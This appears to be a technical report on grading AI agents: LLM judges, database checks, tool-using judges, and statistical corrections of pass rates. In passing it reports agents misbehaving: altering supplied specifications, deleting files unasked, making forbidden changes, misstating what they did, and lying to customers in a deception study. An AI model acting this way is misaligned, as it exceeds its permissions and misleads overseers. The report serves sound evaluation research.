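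The experiment's main judge was a small model from 2025, all its judges came from OpenAI, and its 11 forbidden changes are too few for precise rates. The two annotators, Im and a colleague, agreed fairly well on whether the agent had handled the task (kappa 0.69) but much less on policy compliance (kappa 0.31), even after they had met to clarify the criterion. Calling every episode compliant would have matched 69% of the final policy labels, more than any of the four graders matched. The study is therefore much stronger evidence about missed failures than about policy compliance.

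Im recommends running the simple rule alongside a judge, since the rule needs no model and only one fact about each task, which is whether it should lead to a change. That fact is easy to supply for test cases written in advance. For live requests, Im suggests specifying it for each type of request. But the right decision often depends on the particular customer or booking, as with the cancellation, so a label for the request type won't always be enough.

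The same experiment tested safeguards in which a model checked each change before the agent made it. The safeguards did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. Based on the records, one reason may be that the checking model saw only the first 800 characters of each message. In one episode it rejected a valid order change five times, the last four because it could not confirm that the order was pending. The order's status began at character 950 of the tool result. Graders that read shortened transcripts can make the same mistake, so a team should check how its software shortens long tool results.

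### Judging tool calls without running them

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested judges only on an agent's choice of tool calls. Each of the 3,808 records has a workplace request, between 8 and 19 available tools and a verified sequence of correct calls. Each request has an easy, a medium and a hard version. The hard version is vaguer but has the same correct calls. Five models proposed calls, and six judges graded the choice of tools, the parameters, the order and the coverage of the request. A program with access to the correct calls graded the same four things. A judge's alignment is how close its marks came to the program's.

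Alignment fell as the requests became harder. Verma and colleagues report that on hard requests, when the judges didn't have the correct calls for reference, all six converged at 77% to 82%. Alignment varied more between agent models, from 69% on the weakest model's calls to 85% on those of Llama 3.3 70B. For any one agent model, the best and worst judges were only about four points apart, so paying for a larger judge gained little.

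The prompt may have contributed to this convergence. When judges had no reference, the prompt's default was full marks. A judge that gave full marks to everything would have an alignment equal to the agent's average mark, whatever the judge's ability. When the researchers changed the default to half marks, alignment rose by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest agent models but by at most one point for the other three. They conclude that the convergence for capable agents is mainly due to the difficulty of the requests.

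Written rubrics helped more than the other changes to the judge. For one combination of judge and agent, separate instructions for each criterion and a fixed reply format raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form prompt. For a second combination, alignment rose by 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones but fell by 0.8 on hard ones. Letting the judge QwQ-32B reason first changed its alignment by no more than 0.3 points in any comparison.

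Showing judges the correct calls helped some of them but lowered alignment by an average of 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly when they graded the order of the calls. Verma and colleagues think these judges relied too heavily on the reference and rejected other valid orders. When they gave Gemini the correct calls for a different request, its alignment on medium and hard requests was the same as with the right reference, so it evidently wasn't using the reference well. If a team already has the correct calls, a program can compare them with the agent's, and a judge can review only the mismatches.

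The program used as the standard is also imperfect. One person checked its marks on 120 hard records and agreed with 92.7% of them overall, but with only 82.5% of the marks for parameters, where the program penalised harmless extras.

### Fixed checks also err

A program that checks actions can be as rigid as the text-matching graders for answers. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts review 1,302 runs by agents that use websites. The runs came from five benchmarks, each with its own rules for deciding success. These rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. In one case, the agent correctly named the national park closest to Portland, Maine, but the rules failed it for writing a full sentence instead of just "Acadia National Park".

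When the rules passed a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time. For each of the 12 judges tested, the experts agreed with less than 70% of the passes, though every judge recognised more of the successful runs than the rules did. The table gives the success rates on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, according to the experts, a GPT-4o judge and the official rules.

| Agent's model | Experts | Judge | Rules |
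|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overestimated every model's success rate, and the rules underestimated it. Despite these opposite errors, both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, whereas the experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead.

Many of the judge's false passes occurred because it accepted the agent's account of events. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart but didn't buy it, and the judge wrote that it had "successfully identified and purchased" the product. Another agent opened the wrong product page but stated in its reasoning that the page was the right one, and the judge accepted this claim. Newer judges probably make fewer of these mistakes, but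 the rules will keep producing false fails until someone rewrites them.

In Im's experiment, the database check wrongly failed 11.2% of episodes. A faulty prepared answer can cause such errors, and policies are often ambiguous enough to allow more than one correct action. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identified seven tau2-bench airline tasks with this problem. The next version of the benchmark, tau3-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven, but left the policy unchanged. Two tasks that depend on the same clause now have opposite answers, since one permits a workaround that the other requires the agent to refuse.

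A database check can also pass an agent that broke the rules but reached the right result, like the HR assistant that skipped the start-date lookup. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found three retail runs in which the agent updated an address after modifying the order, although the policy requires updating the address first. All three got full marks because the final data was correct. The paper also notes that no retail scoring criterion covers whether the agent verified the customer's identity at the right point. If that step matters, the team needs to check the tool calls separately.

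The comparison should cover data the agent had no reason to touch as well as the record it was supposed to change, because a check limited to the requested result would miss unrequested changes elsewhere. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared files before and after coding agents worked on them. One agent, smolagents running GPT-5, altered the supplied description of the function it was writing in 50.5% of code-writing tasks, while a judge found that it missed the task's objective in only 9.5%. In file-management tasks, the same agent deleted files without being asked in 24% of cases.

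When a program can't easily check a rule, asking a judge narrow questions may work better than asking for a general verdict. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) tested seven policies on 1,980 older customer-service runs. Each policy prohibited one kind of completed change, such as cancelling a flight. A 31-billion-parameter model reading the raw transcripts had an AUROC between 0.75 and 1.00, depending on the policy. This task was easier than Im's because the model only had to decide whether a change had happened, not whether the circumstances justified it.

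Even here, the program that produced the labels at first paired some completed actions with unrelated results, because it matched tool calls to results by ID number and most runs reused the numbers. The researchers corrected this fault. Programs that read tool calls need to be tested on real transcripts, just as judges do.

### Judges that inspect the results themselves

A judge can also use tools. It might open the files an agent produced, query the database or run the agent's program before giving a verdict. Researchers call this approach "agent-as-a-judge". The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines it as basing a verdict on explicit checks and their results. For the HR assistant, such a judge could look up the leave request in the portal instead of relying on the message as evidence that it exists.

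*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a typical case, in which an agent had to write a script to edit a million-line file. The judge read the transcript, opened the files and inspected the finished workspace. It then reported that the script used only permitted commands and that the output was identical to the expected file. The paper is mainly about confirmation bias, and it concludes that access to evidence doesn't make these judges immune to it.

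The approach takes its name from an earlier paper, *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), which tested it on agents that build AI software. Three experts spent about 58 hours deciding whether the agents had met each requirement, then 28.5 more resolving their disagreements through debate. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, the inspecting judge matched human verdicts about 90% of the time on 55 tasks with 365 requirements, while ordinary judges typically match 60% to 70%. The inspecting judge took about two hours and cost $31, compared with 86.5 hours and $1,298 for the human evaluation. But the tasks were all of one kind, and they produced files that a judge could easily open.

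*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, with 155 tasks in web research, file and database management, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to recreate the computer's final state for the judge to examine. The score is F1, which combines the share of passed runs that had really succeeded with the share of successful runs that the judge passed.

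| Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (low reasoning) | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | Not tested |

Tools raised both scores by about 13 points. DeepSeek with tools beat the best judges without them, but GPT-5 mini with tools did worse than Gemini 3 Pro without them. Shi and colleagues' conclusion that judges with tools beat the best judges without them is therefore true only of DeepSeek. The scores also make the judges look better than they are, since a judge that passed everything would have an F1 of about 67 on a set with equal numbers of successes and failures. GPT-5 mini's score with tools is only a few points higher.

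Allowing the judge more steps improved its results, but more reasoning did not reliably do so. GPT-5 mini scored 76.0 at medium effort and 73.8 at high effort. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested eleven judge models on long computer tasks and found that tools did not consistently help. Its test runs look complete but miss a detail of the instructions or have an unwanted side effect. A judge with full access to the data can still fail to check the field that is wrong.

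This suggests combining the approach with a list of things to verify, such as the employee's name, the start date of the leave and whether any other requests were created. Predefined database queries can handle many of these checks, so the judge only has to inspect what the team couldn't specify in advance. A judge with tools can also change data by mistake, so it should have read-only access or work on a copy.

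### An ordering agent whose release check ignored its judge

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a working agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A program held test conversations with the agent, mostly five to nine customer messages long. A language-model judge scored each conversation, and an automatic release check passed or failed it. People then read the full transcripts and tool calls.

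In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the automatic system had captured two (22%). In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, but the release check failed none of the conversations. The release check did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. Its zero therefore does not measure what the judge noticed, although the paper presents both figures as the judge's recall, meaning the share of real problems it catches.

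In its notes on a set of 220 conversations, however, the judge recorded a suspected fault in 125, and 114 of these notes concerned the shopping cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. The judge could score only the customer's intent, the brand's voice and personalization. It put 113 of the 114 notes under "brand voice", where someone checking for ordering faults would be unlikely to look. People identified 30 recurring problems over the whole project, and the judge had no category for half of them, including errors in the cart and failures to respect an allergy.

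Many of these faults depend on several messages. In one test, the customer says, "I just realised I'm allergic to dairy — go ahead and confirm anyway", and the agent has to check whether the cart already contains dairy. In another, "just confirm my order" refers to a proposal made before two questions about caffeine. A judge that scores each reply separately can't catch such faults reliably. The judge needs the whole conversation and, preferably, the contents of the cart before and after each message.

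Zhang and colleagues argue that the judge often detected the defects but the system discarded its notes. That is plausible, but they didn't check whether the 125 notes were correct. Two people labelled 80 conversations without seeing the judge's notes. One found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%), whereas the judge noted suspected defects in 57% of the conversations it graded. The people probably missed some, since most of their disagreements were over real defects that only one of them had caught, but many of the judge's notes may also have been false alarms. Connecting the notes directly to the release check could have blocked more than half of all conversations.

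A safer first step would be to add the missing categories, have people check a sample of the notes in each, and let only the reliable categories block a release. The team can then test the whole process with a conversation that contains a known serious fault, such as an order that ignores an allergy, and confirm that the release stops.

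## Measuring a grader's errors and correcting the pass rate

A grader that is accurate on one kind of task can be too strict or too lenient on another, so a team has to measure its own grader's error rates before relying on the pass rate. Teams usually do this by damaging good answers on purpose and checking whether the grader fails them, or by comparing its verdicts with human labels. If the team knows the grader's sensitivity (the share of good answers it passes) and specificity (the share of bad answers it fails), it can estimate the true share of good answers from the pass rate.

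### Testing a grader on damaged answers

Microsoft's *Who evaluates the evaluators?* describes how the Copilot Studio team tests its graders. The team sets up a test agent with a narrow purpose, then generates realistic questions for it and an answer to each that meets the required standard. It then puts one specific fault into each of some of the answers and records which answers it changed and how. The team uses this record as the set of correct verdicts.

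For the parental-leave question, answers B, C and D could all serve as damaged copies of the expected answer. A completeness grader should fail B and pass D. If it also fails D, something other than completeness is affecting its grades.

Microsoft's team tracks a true positive rate, the share of bad answers that the grader flags, and a true negative rate, the share of intact answers that it accepts. Earlier sections call these specificity and sensitivity, respectively. The post doesn't publish either rate for any grader, so customers can't use them to correct their own results.

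False answers written to test a judge can be faulty. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, describes a Turkish and English test set in which language models wrote the false answers. The software applied the same length limit to these answers as to the judge's replies, which cut one model's false answers to a few words. Ballı recommends having a program edit a known good answer instead, because comparing the two texts then shows whether the edit worked. In a small trial, this comparison caught every fault of the same kind.

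However, a text comparison can't show whether the edit made the answer bad. For *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a language model inserted errors into research papers, and people checked 40 of these edits. They judged 33 to be real errors, 2 not to be errors and 5 ambiguous. A perfect grader would flag between 33 and 38 of the 40, so its measured specificity could be as low as 82.5%. To catch such cases, *Time to REFLECT* (2026) has people check that each edit introduces only the intended fault and that the original didn't already contain it.

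The good answers in the test should vary too. If they all resembled the expected answer, a grader that wrongly fails paraphrases like answer A could still appear to have perfect sensitivity. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) reverses the meaning of some answers and rewrites others without changing their meaning, by paraphrasing them or altering their format or length. Answers that keep their meaning should also keep their original verdicts.

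### Planted faults and real mistakes

Planted faults seem easier to find than real ones. In the study of medical notes by Fox and colleagues, one judge ranked the flawed note below the correct one in 94% of pairs when the researchers constructed a false statement, but in 83% when physicians selected the errors. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested systems that review research papers, and every system did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a language model had inserted. The judge of refund agents described earlier caught all 200 planted faults that left the reply unchanged, but only 6 of the 13 faulty runs that the agent produced on its own.

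One reason may be that a planted fault is usually alone. By the count of Fox and colleagues' procedure, the medical notes in the test were missing an average of 1.1 facts each, while real notes from commercial products were missing 2.0. At the same thresholds, the procedure detected many more omissions on the real notes but also raised many more false alarms, and the team had to set the thresholds again. Artificial tests can therefore misstate both error rates.

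A grader's accuracy also depends on the type of text. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that judges were substantially worse at grading real students' mathematical reasoning than at grading comparable machine-written work. An agent's answers are machine-written, so that gap may not affect them, but it is another reason to test a grader on the material it will grade.

Damaged answers are still useful for rejecting a grader that misses obvious faults, or for checking that a new prompt hasn't made a grader worse. But they give a poor estimate of the specificity used to correct the pass rate.

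### Human labels and thresholds set in advance

Having people label a random sample of the agent's own answers avoids the problem of artificial faults. A team can decide before the test how accurate the grader has to be, to keep itself from explaining away a poor result.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) used this approach to choose a judge to detect lies by customer-service agents. Two annotators labelled 60 conversations, 30 for developing the grading prompt and 30 after the prompt was final. A judge had to reach a kappa of at least 0.70 on both sets, and people could reject no more than 15% of the lies it reported. Three of the five candidates failed, each with a kappa below 0.70 on the first set.

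Sets of 30 are too small to distinguish between judges of similar quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on the first set with a kappa of 0.64, then agreed with every human label on the second. Its kappa over both sets was 0.81, almost the same as that of GPT-5.1, which passed and became the main judge.

Passing the test also didn't guarantee that judges would produce similar lie rates. The researchers regraded stored conversations from three agents with each judge. The lie rates measured with Claude Haiku 4.5, the other judge that passed, differed from those measured with GPT-5.1 by an average of 6.8 percentage points, while those measured with the rejected Gemini model differed by only 3.4. Some of Haiku's difference came from replies in the wrong format, which the software counted as "no lie". An acceptance threshold can exclude a bad judge, but a team that wants to know the true pass rate still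 needs estimates of both error rates.

The estimates of sensitivity and specificity are uncertain too. In the two-by-two table from the first section, the specificity of 70% is estimated from only 20 bad answers, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. The 80 good answers give a much more precise estimate of sensitivity. This imbalance is typical of a good agent, because a random sample of its answers contains few bad ones.

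### Whether the errors even out

Microsoft says that Copilot Studio's analytics for live answers may grade a single response wrongly, but that the aggregate "should be accurate for most cases". The aggregate would be accurate if there were about as many false passes as false fails.

Let the true rate be the share of answers that are really good. The grader passes some of the good answers and, by mistake, some of the bad ones:

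expected pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

expected pass rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

For a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the expected measured pass rate is 0.6 × true pass rate + 0.3. The table applies this formula to 100 answers.

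| Good answers | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 15 | 60% |
| 60 | 54 | 12 | 66% |
| 70 | 63 | 9 | 72% |
| 75 | 67.5 | 7.5 | 75% |
| 90 | 81 | 3 | 84% |

The two errors cancel in the 75% row, which is the balance point from the first section. When the true pass rate is 70%, the measured rate is two points too high, which most teams could accept, but at 50% it is ten points too high. A real gain of ten points, from 60% to 70%, is measured as a gain of six.

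Grading more answers reduces the random variation in the pass rate but doesn't remove the bias caused by the grader's errors. In simulations of this grader with 1,000 test answers, Lee and colleagues found that the usual 95% confidence interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, except near the point where the errors cancel.

Real judges' false passes and false fails sometimes cancel out in the pass rate, but not always. In the customer-service study by Im, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy document wrongly passed 13.1% of the episodes and wrongly failed 13.2%, so its pass rate was almost exactly right even though it misjudged about 26% of them. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini wrongly passed 39.9% and wrongly failed 1.8%, which made its pass rate 38 percentage points too high. In the fire-safety study, a strict judge's pass rate was ten points too low.

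GPT-5.6 Sol's accurate total was also partly luck. Its errors imply a sensitivity of about 0.77 and a specificity of about 0.70. At those rates, wrong passes and wrong failures cancel when 57% of the episodes are good, which is the share that people judged to be good. If the agents improved so that 80% of episodes were good, the same judge would report about 67%.

Microsoft's claim is therefore plausible if the grader is very accurate or the agent's true rate happens to be near the point where the errors cancel, but there is no general reason to expect it to hold. Users can't easily check the claim, because the analytics cover only a sample of sessions and don't show which questions led to poor ratings. A team would have to label its own sample of answers and compare the totals.

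A judge that agrees closely with people can still make two equally good systems look different. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated comparisons of two systems using significance tests on a judge's raw scores. The tests too often found a difference where none existed. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of this error was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that when scores have little random noise, even a small bias becomes statistically significant.

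### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also have false positives and false negatives. It solves the formula above for the true rate:

corrected rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the example grader, a pass rate of 72% becomes (0.72 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 70%. A team that swapped Microsoft's two rates would get (0.72 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.6, or 103%. A pass rate above 100% is obviously wrong, but with other numbers the same mistake might be harder to notice.

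Overestimating specificity also distorts the correction. Suppose the grader fails 90% of artificially damaged answers but only 70% of the agent's real mistakes. A correction that used the 90% would turn the uncorrected pass rate of 72% into 77.5%, which is further from the true 70%.

The corrected rate needs a confidence interval that accounts for the limited numbers of test answers, human-labeled good answers and human-labeled bad answers. Dividing by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 magnifies the uncertainty from all three. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend also includes a small adjustment for limited sample size.

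Suppose the team measured its grader on the 100 labelled answers in the two-by-two table, then ran a new version of the agent on 1,000 questions and got a pass rate of 72%. The corrected rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 54% to 82%. Running the agent on a million questions would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labelled answers, especially the 20 bad ones.

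Statisticians call the labelled answers a calibration sample. Lee and colleagues calculate how large it must be, assuming an unlimited number of test answers and equal numbers of good and bad labelled ones. For this grader and a raw pass rate of 30%, they report that about 200 labels make the interval narrower than ten percentage points. But a raw rate of 30% corrects to a true rate of zero, and cutting off the part of the interval below zero makes the interval narrower. At a more ordinary raw pass rate of 70%, their formula gives more than 500 labels.

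They also propose a way to label fewer answers. The team first labels about ten good and ten bad answers, then uses the results to decide how many more of each to label. It needs more good answers if the pass rate is high, and more bad ones if the grader makes most of its mistakes on bad answers. The team doesn't know which answers are bad until someone has read them. If it looked for bad answers only among those the grader failed, the sample would contain no false passes and the measured specificity would be too high.

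Because the correction needs so many labels, a team might get a better estimate of the true rate from human labels alone. If 70% of the new agent's answers were good, labelling 100 random answers would give an interval of about nine points either way, compared with about 14 for the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise for the same number of labels. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even when half the answers are good, which is the best case for the correction. If both are 90%, the correction is more precise for true rates between 17% and 83%.

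None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena's comparisons of chatbots was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The correction also lets the team reuse its old labels for each new version of the agent if the grader's error rates stay the same, whereas human-only grading needs new labels every time.

### Prediction-powered inference

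Prediction-powered inference, published in 2023, doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity. It measures how far the grader's pass rate is from the human one on a labelled sample, then removes that difference from the pass rate on the other answers:

corrected rate = pass rate on unlabelled answers − (grader's pass rate on labelled answers − human pass rate on labelled answers)

Suppose the team labels a random 100 of the new agent's 1,000 answers. The grader passes 75 of these and people pass 71, so the grader's pass rate is four points too high. If the grader passes 72% of the other 900, subtracting those four points gives a corrected rate of 68%.

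A later version, PPI++, decides how much weight to give the grader:

corrected rate = human pass rate on labelled answers + weight × (grader's pass rate on unlabelled answers − grader's pass rate on labelled answers)

A weight of 1 gives the same 68%, and a weight of 0 gives the estimate from the human labels alone, 71%. The software sets the weight to make the estimate as precise as possible. For a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the weight would be about 0.56 here, which gives 69.3%. The interval would extend about seven points either way, compared with nine for the human labels alone. The grader's verdicts then improve precision as much as about 50 extra human labels would.

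Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that with large samples from the same source, even the original PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. For pass/fail verdicts, a well-tuned PPI++ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions.

They tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with each of three other chatbots, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and 10% of the votes were used for calibration. The 90% intervals from Rogan–Gladen averaged 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which is too wide to be useful. The intervals averaged 35 to 44 points for the original prediction-powered method and 27 to 30 for PPI++.

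The judges were poor. Their sensitivity and specificity added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where guessing gives 1. Each calibration sample had only 41 to 49 votes, and the standard formula gives a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide from those votes alone, without the judge. Even the best method therefore seems to have gained little or nothing from these judges. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests using a judge only if the square of its correlation with human scores is at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The example grader falls just short of 0.4, at about 0.38 when 70% of answers are good. Arawjo's software also does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels.

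*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) offers a third option for small samples. Its method estimates the true rate and the judge's error rates together, but limits the error rates to a range that is plausible given the human labels. This adds some bias but reduces random variation. The method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% in a version that treats answers separately according to the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

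### When the agent changes

The better method depends partly on whether the labelled answers come from the same agent as the new ones. Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference can go wrong when the share of good answers changes, while Rogan–Gladen requires only that the grader's error rates stay the same.

In the first section's example, the pass rate was 78% for an agent with 80% good answers and 54% for a second agent with 40%. If the team uses the first agent's labels to correct the second agent's pass rate, prediction-powered inference adds two points and gives 56%. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.54 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 40%, which is correct. Chen and colleagues leave changed data to future work, so their result about precision doesn't cover this case.

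But the error rates may change with the agent. A new model might make fewer mistakes but ones that are harder to spot, or write in a style that the judge tends to score higher. If the second agent's mistakes were subtle enough to lower the grader's specificity from 0.7 to 0.5, the agent's measured pass rate would be 66%. The Rogan–Gladen correction with the old error rates would lower that to 60%, still 20 points too high.

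*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can affect a comparison. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers. The table shows the estimated difference in accuracy, in percentage points with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge. A positive figure means Gemma is better.

| Method | Mathematics (true difference +0.3) | Biology (true difference +4.8) |
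|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, one calibration sample for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, one sample for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, one sample for each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was better, but the raw pass rates favoured Qwen by 13 points, and the shared correction widened the gap to 33. The judge was much better at grading Qwen's answers. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, so one pair of error rates could not describe both. PPI++ identified the better model but overstated the difference, and its interval just missed the true difference.

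Fiedler recommends publishing this sum for each model, with confidence intervals, and weakening the conclusion if the sum is low or differs between models. The mathematics result shows that this check isn't enough. The two sums were 0.40 and 0.52, close enough that chance could explain the gap, but the shared correction still produced a clear difference between two nearly equal models.

The dispute is therefore mostly about which assumptions a team can defend. If the team is evaluating one agent and has a fresh random sample of labels, PPI++ seems the best choice. Rogan–Gladen is more useful when the labels are old and the share of good answers has changed, but the team should label a small new sample to check that the error rates haven't changed too. To compare two agents, especially ones built on different models, the team should label answers from both.

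### When no correction can help

The customer-service study has an extreme example of a judge whose pass rate can't be corrected. People considered 56.8% of the episodes good and 43.2% bad. The main judge's false passes made up 39.9% of all episodes, so it caught only about 8% of the bad ones. Its sensitivity was about 0.97, so the divisor in the Rogan–Gladen formula, calculated from the unrounded rates, is only about 0.045.

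With these error rates, an agent that handled every request badly would have a measured pass rate of about 92%, and a perfect agent about 97%. The full range is less than five points wide, so a one-point change in the measured pass rate changes the corrected rate by about 22 points.

In the study's own data, for example, the labelled sample implies a pass rate of 94.9% across all episodes, but the judge actually passed 95.6%. The corrected pass rate is 57% using the first figure and 73% using the second. That gap understates the uncertainty because the correction treats the judge's two error rates as exact. If the judge's specificity were 3% instead of 8%, the divisor would be almost zero.

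PPI++ would be safer with this judge because it would give the verdicts almost no weight and rely on the human labels, but the judge would then add almost nothing. The team needs either a better grader, such as a check of the database, or enough human labels to estimate the pass rate without a judge.

### When the human labels disagree

These methods all treat human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues say so, assuming either that people agree or that the team has a rule for settling disagreements. Mistakes in the labels make a grader look worse than it is. Suppose a perfect grader checks 100 answers, 70 of them good, and the labellers wrongly label 10% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones. They label 66 answers good, of which the grader passes 63, and 34 bad, of which it fails 27. Its measured specificity is 27/34, or 79%, although it made no mistakes. The Rogan–Gladen correction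 would then change its correct pass rate of 70% to 66%, the share of answers the labellers called good.

A correction brings the pass rate closer to what the labellers would have said, including their mistakes. If two labellers have different standards, the correction can't show whose is right. In the study of the coffee-ordering agent, one person found defects in 19% of the conversations and another in 11%. The corrected pass rate would be around 81% with the first person's labels and around 89% with the second's.

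Labellers usually settle their disagreements by discussing them. In Im's study, the two labellers disagreed about at least one of their three questions in 62 of 120 episodes. They settled these in a meeting, recorded a reason for each decision and kept the original labels. Im then repeated the analysis using only the labels on which the two had initially agreed. The main conclusions about whether the agent handled the task correctly didn't change, but the ranking of the graders on policy compliance did, so Im doesn't claim to know which grader is best on that question. One weakness of this check is that the cases on which people agree immediately are probably easier for the grader too.

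If people still disagree after discussing clear instructions, there may be no single true pass rate to estimate. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the spread of human opinions instead. For the HR assistant, a team might report that the strictest reviewer would pass 81% of the answers and the most lenient 89%. It might then decide which standard applies before using either figure to approve a release.

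## Feedback on graders and what it changes

When a person disagrees with a verdict, the disagreement counts towards the grader's error rate and is an example of a mistake to fix. Many evaluation products let people report such mistakes while they read the results. The effect of a report depends on who receives it and how they use it.

### Rating the answer or rating the verdict

Copilot Studio has two sets of thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Employees use one set to rate an agent's answers, and the team that built the agent sees the totals on its analytics page. Microsoft released this set in June 2025 and has it on by default. Team members use the other set when they open a test result, to rate the grader's verdict, and they can add a comment, which goes to Microsoft. Microsoft says this rating covers how well the evaluation method assessed the response, "not whether the response itself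 was correct".

The two ratings can therefore differ for the same test case. The table shows the correct ratings for answer A, the good paraphrase, and answer C, which gives 26 weeks of leave instead of 16.

| | If the grader passes it | If the grader fails it |
|---|---|---|
| A (good) | Answer up, verdict up | Answer up, verdict down |
| C (bad) | Answer down, verdict down | Answer down, verdict up |

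Someone who sees that C is wrong and clicks thumbs down beside a "fail" verdict has reported a correct verdict as a mistake.

Microsoft says in its documentation only that this feedback helps improve evaluations "over time". *Who evaluates the evaluators?* adds that when real examples reveal gaps in a grader, Microsoft's data scientists use what they learn in their grader tests. They write and generate their own examples for these tests instead of using customer data, though some are inspired by conversations that partner companies have shared. A complaint about answer A would therefore more likely lead to a similar, invented test case than to a test on answer A itself.

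Microsoft doesn't say that feedback changes the verdict a person rated. It also gives no timetable for changes to the grader and no measured gain from past feedback. A team that wants its corrections to have a definite effect should keep its own record of each answer, the grader's verdict and the correct verdict.

### What a team can do with one correction

Suppose a judge fails answer A because "the response does not state the 16 weeks of paid parental leave". A reviewer changes the verdict to a pass and writes, "Sixteen weeks off with pay is the same benefit in other words."

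The team can add this case to the judge's prompt as an example, including the question, the answer, the right verdict and the reviewer's reason. LangSmith, a testing product from LangChain, inserts human corrections into the prompt automatically. The example should help the judge grade similar paraphrases, but perhaps not an answer that says "112 days".

A rewritten instruction such as "Accept any wording that gives the same facts, including numbers written as words or in other units" can cover more cases. But a judge may apply a broad instruction too generously and pass "up to sixteen weeks", which promises less, so the team should test the new instruction on bad answers as well as on A.

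Databricks' *MemAlign* describes an open-source method of the same name that combines examples and instructions. A model turns the reviewer's comment into a general guideline, and the software also stores the case itself. When a new answer arrives, the judge's prompt includes all the guidelines and the most similar stored cases. Finding those cases adds about a second per answer. If the company changes its policy, the team can delete the corrections that no longer apply.

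Corrections can also serve as training data. The training program gives the model the grading prompt for answer A and adjusts the model to make "pass" a more likely reply. A single correction has little effect, so training usually takes hundreds or thousands of them.

Finally, the team can keep answer A as a test case for the judge, labelled "pass", and run it again whenever someone changes the judge. The test shows whether a fix worked and whether the mistake has come back, but it doesn't fix the mistake itself. The same case shouldn't also be an example in the judge's prompt, because the prompt would then contain the right verdict.

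Another method translates the judge's verdicts without changing the judge. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) used up to 100 labelled examples per task to learn which human label each of the judge's labels usually corresponds to. In a medical task, for example, the judge's "non-serious" corresponded to nurses' "not medical". Agreement with human labels on the remaining examples rose by an average of 142% over 29 tasks. Such large gains are possible when a judge and people use labels differently. The method can do little for a pass/fail judge, since the only possible translations are to keep all its verdicts, reverse them all or give every answer the same verdict.

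### Measured gains

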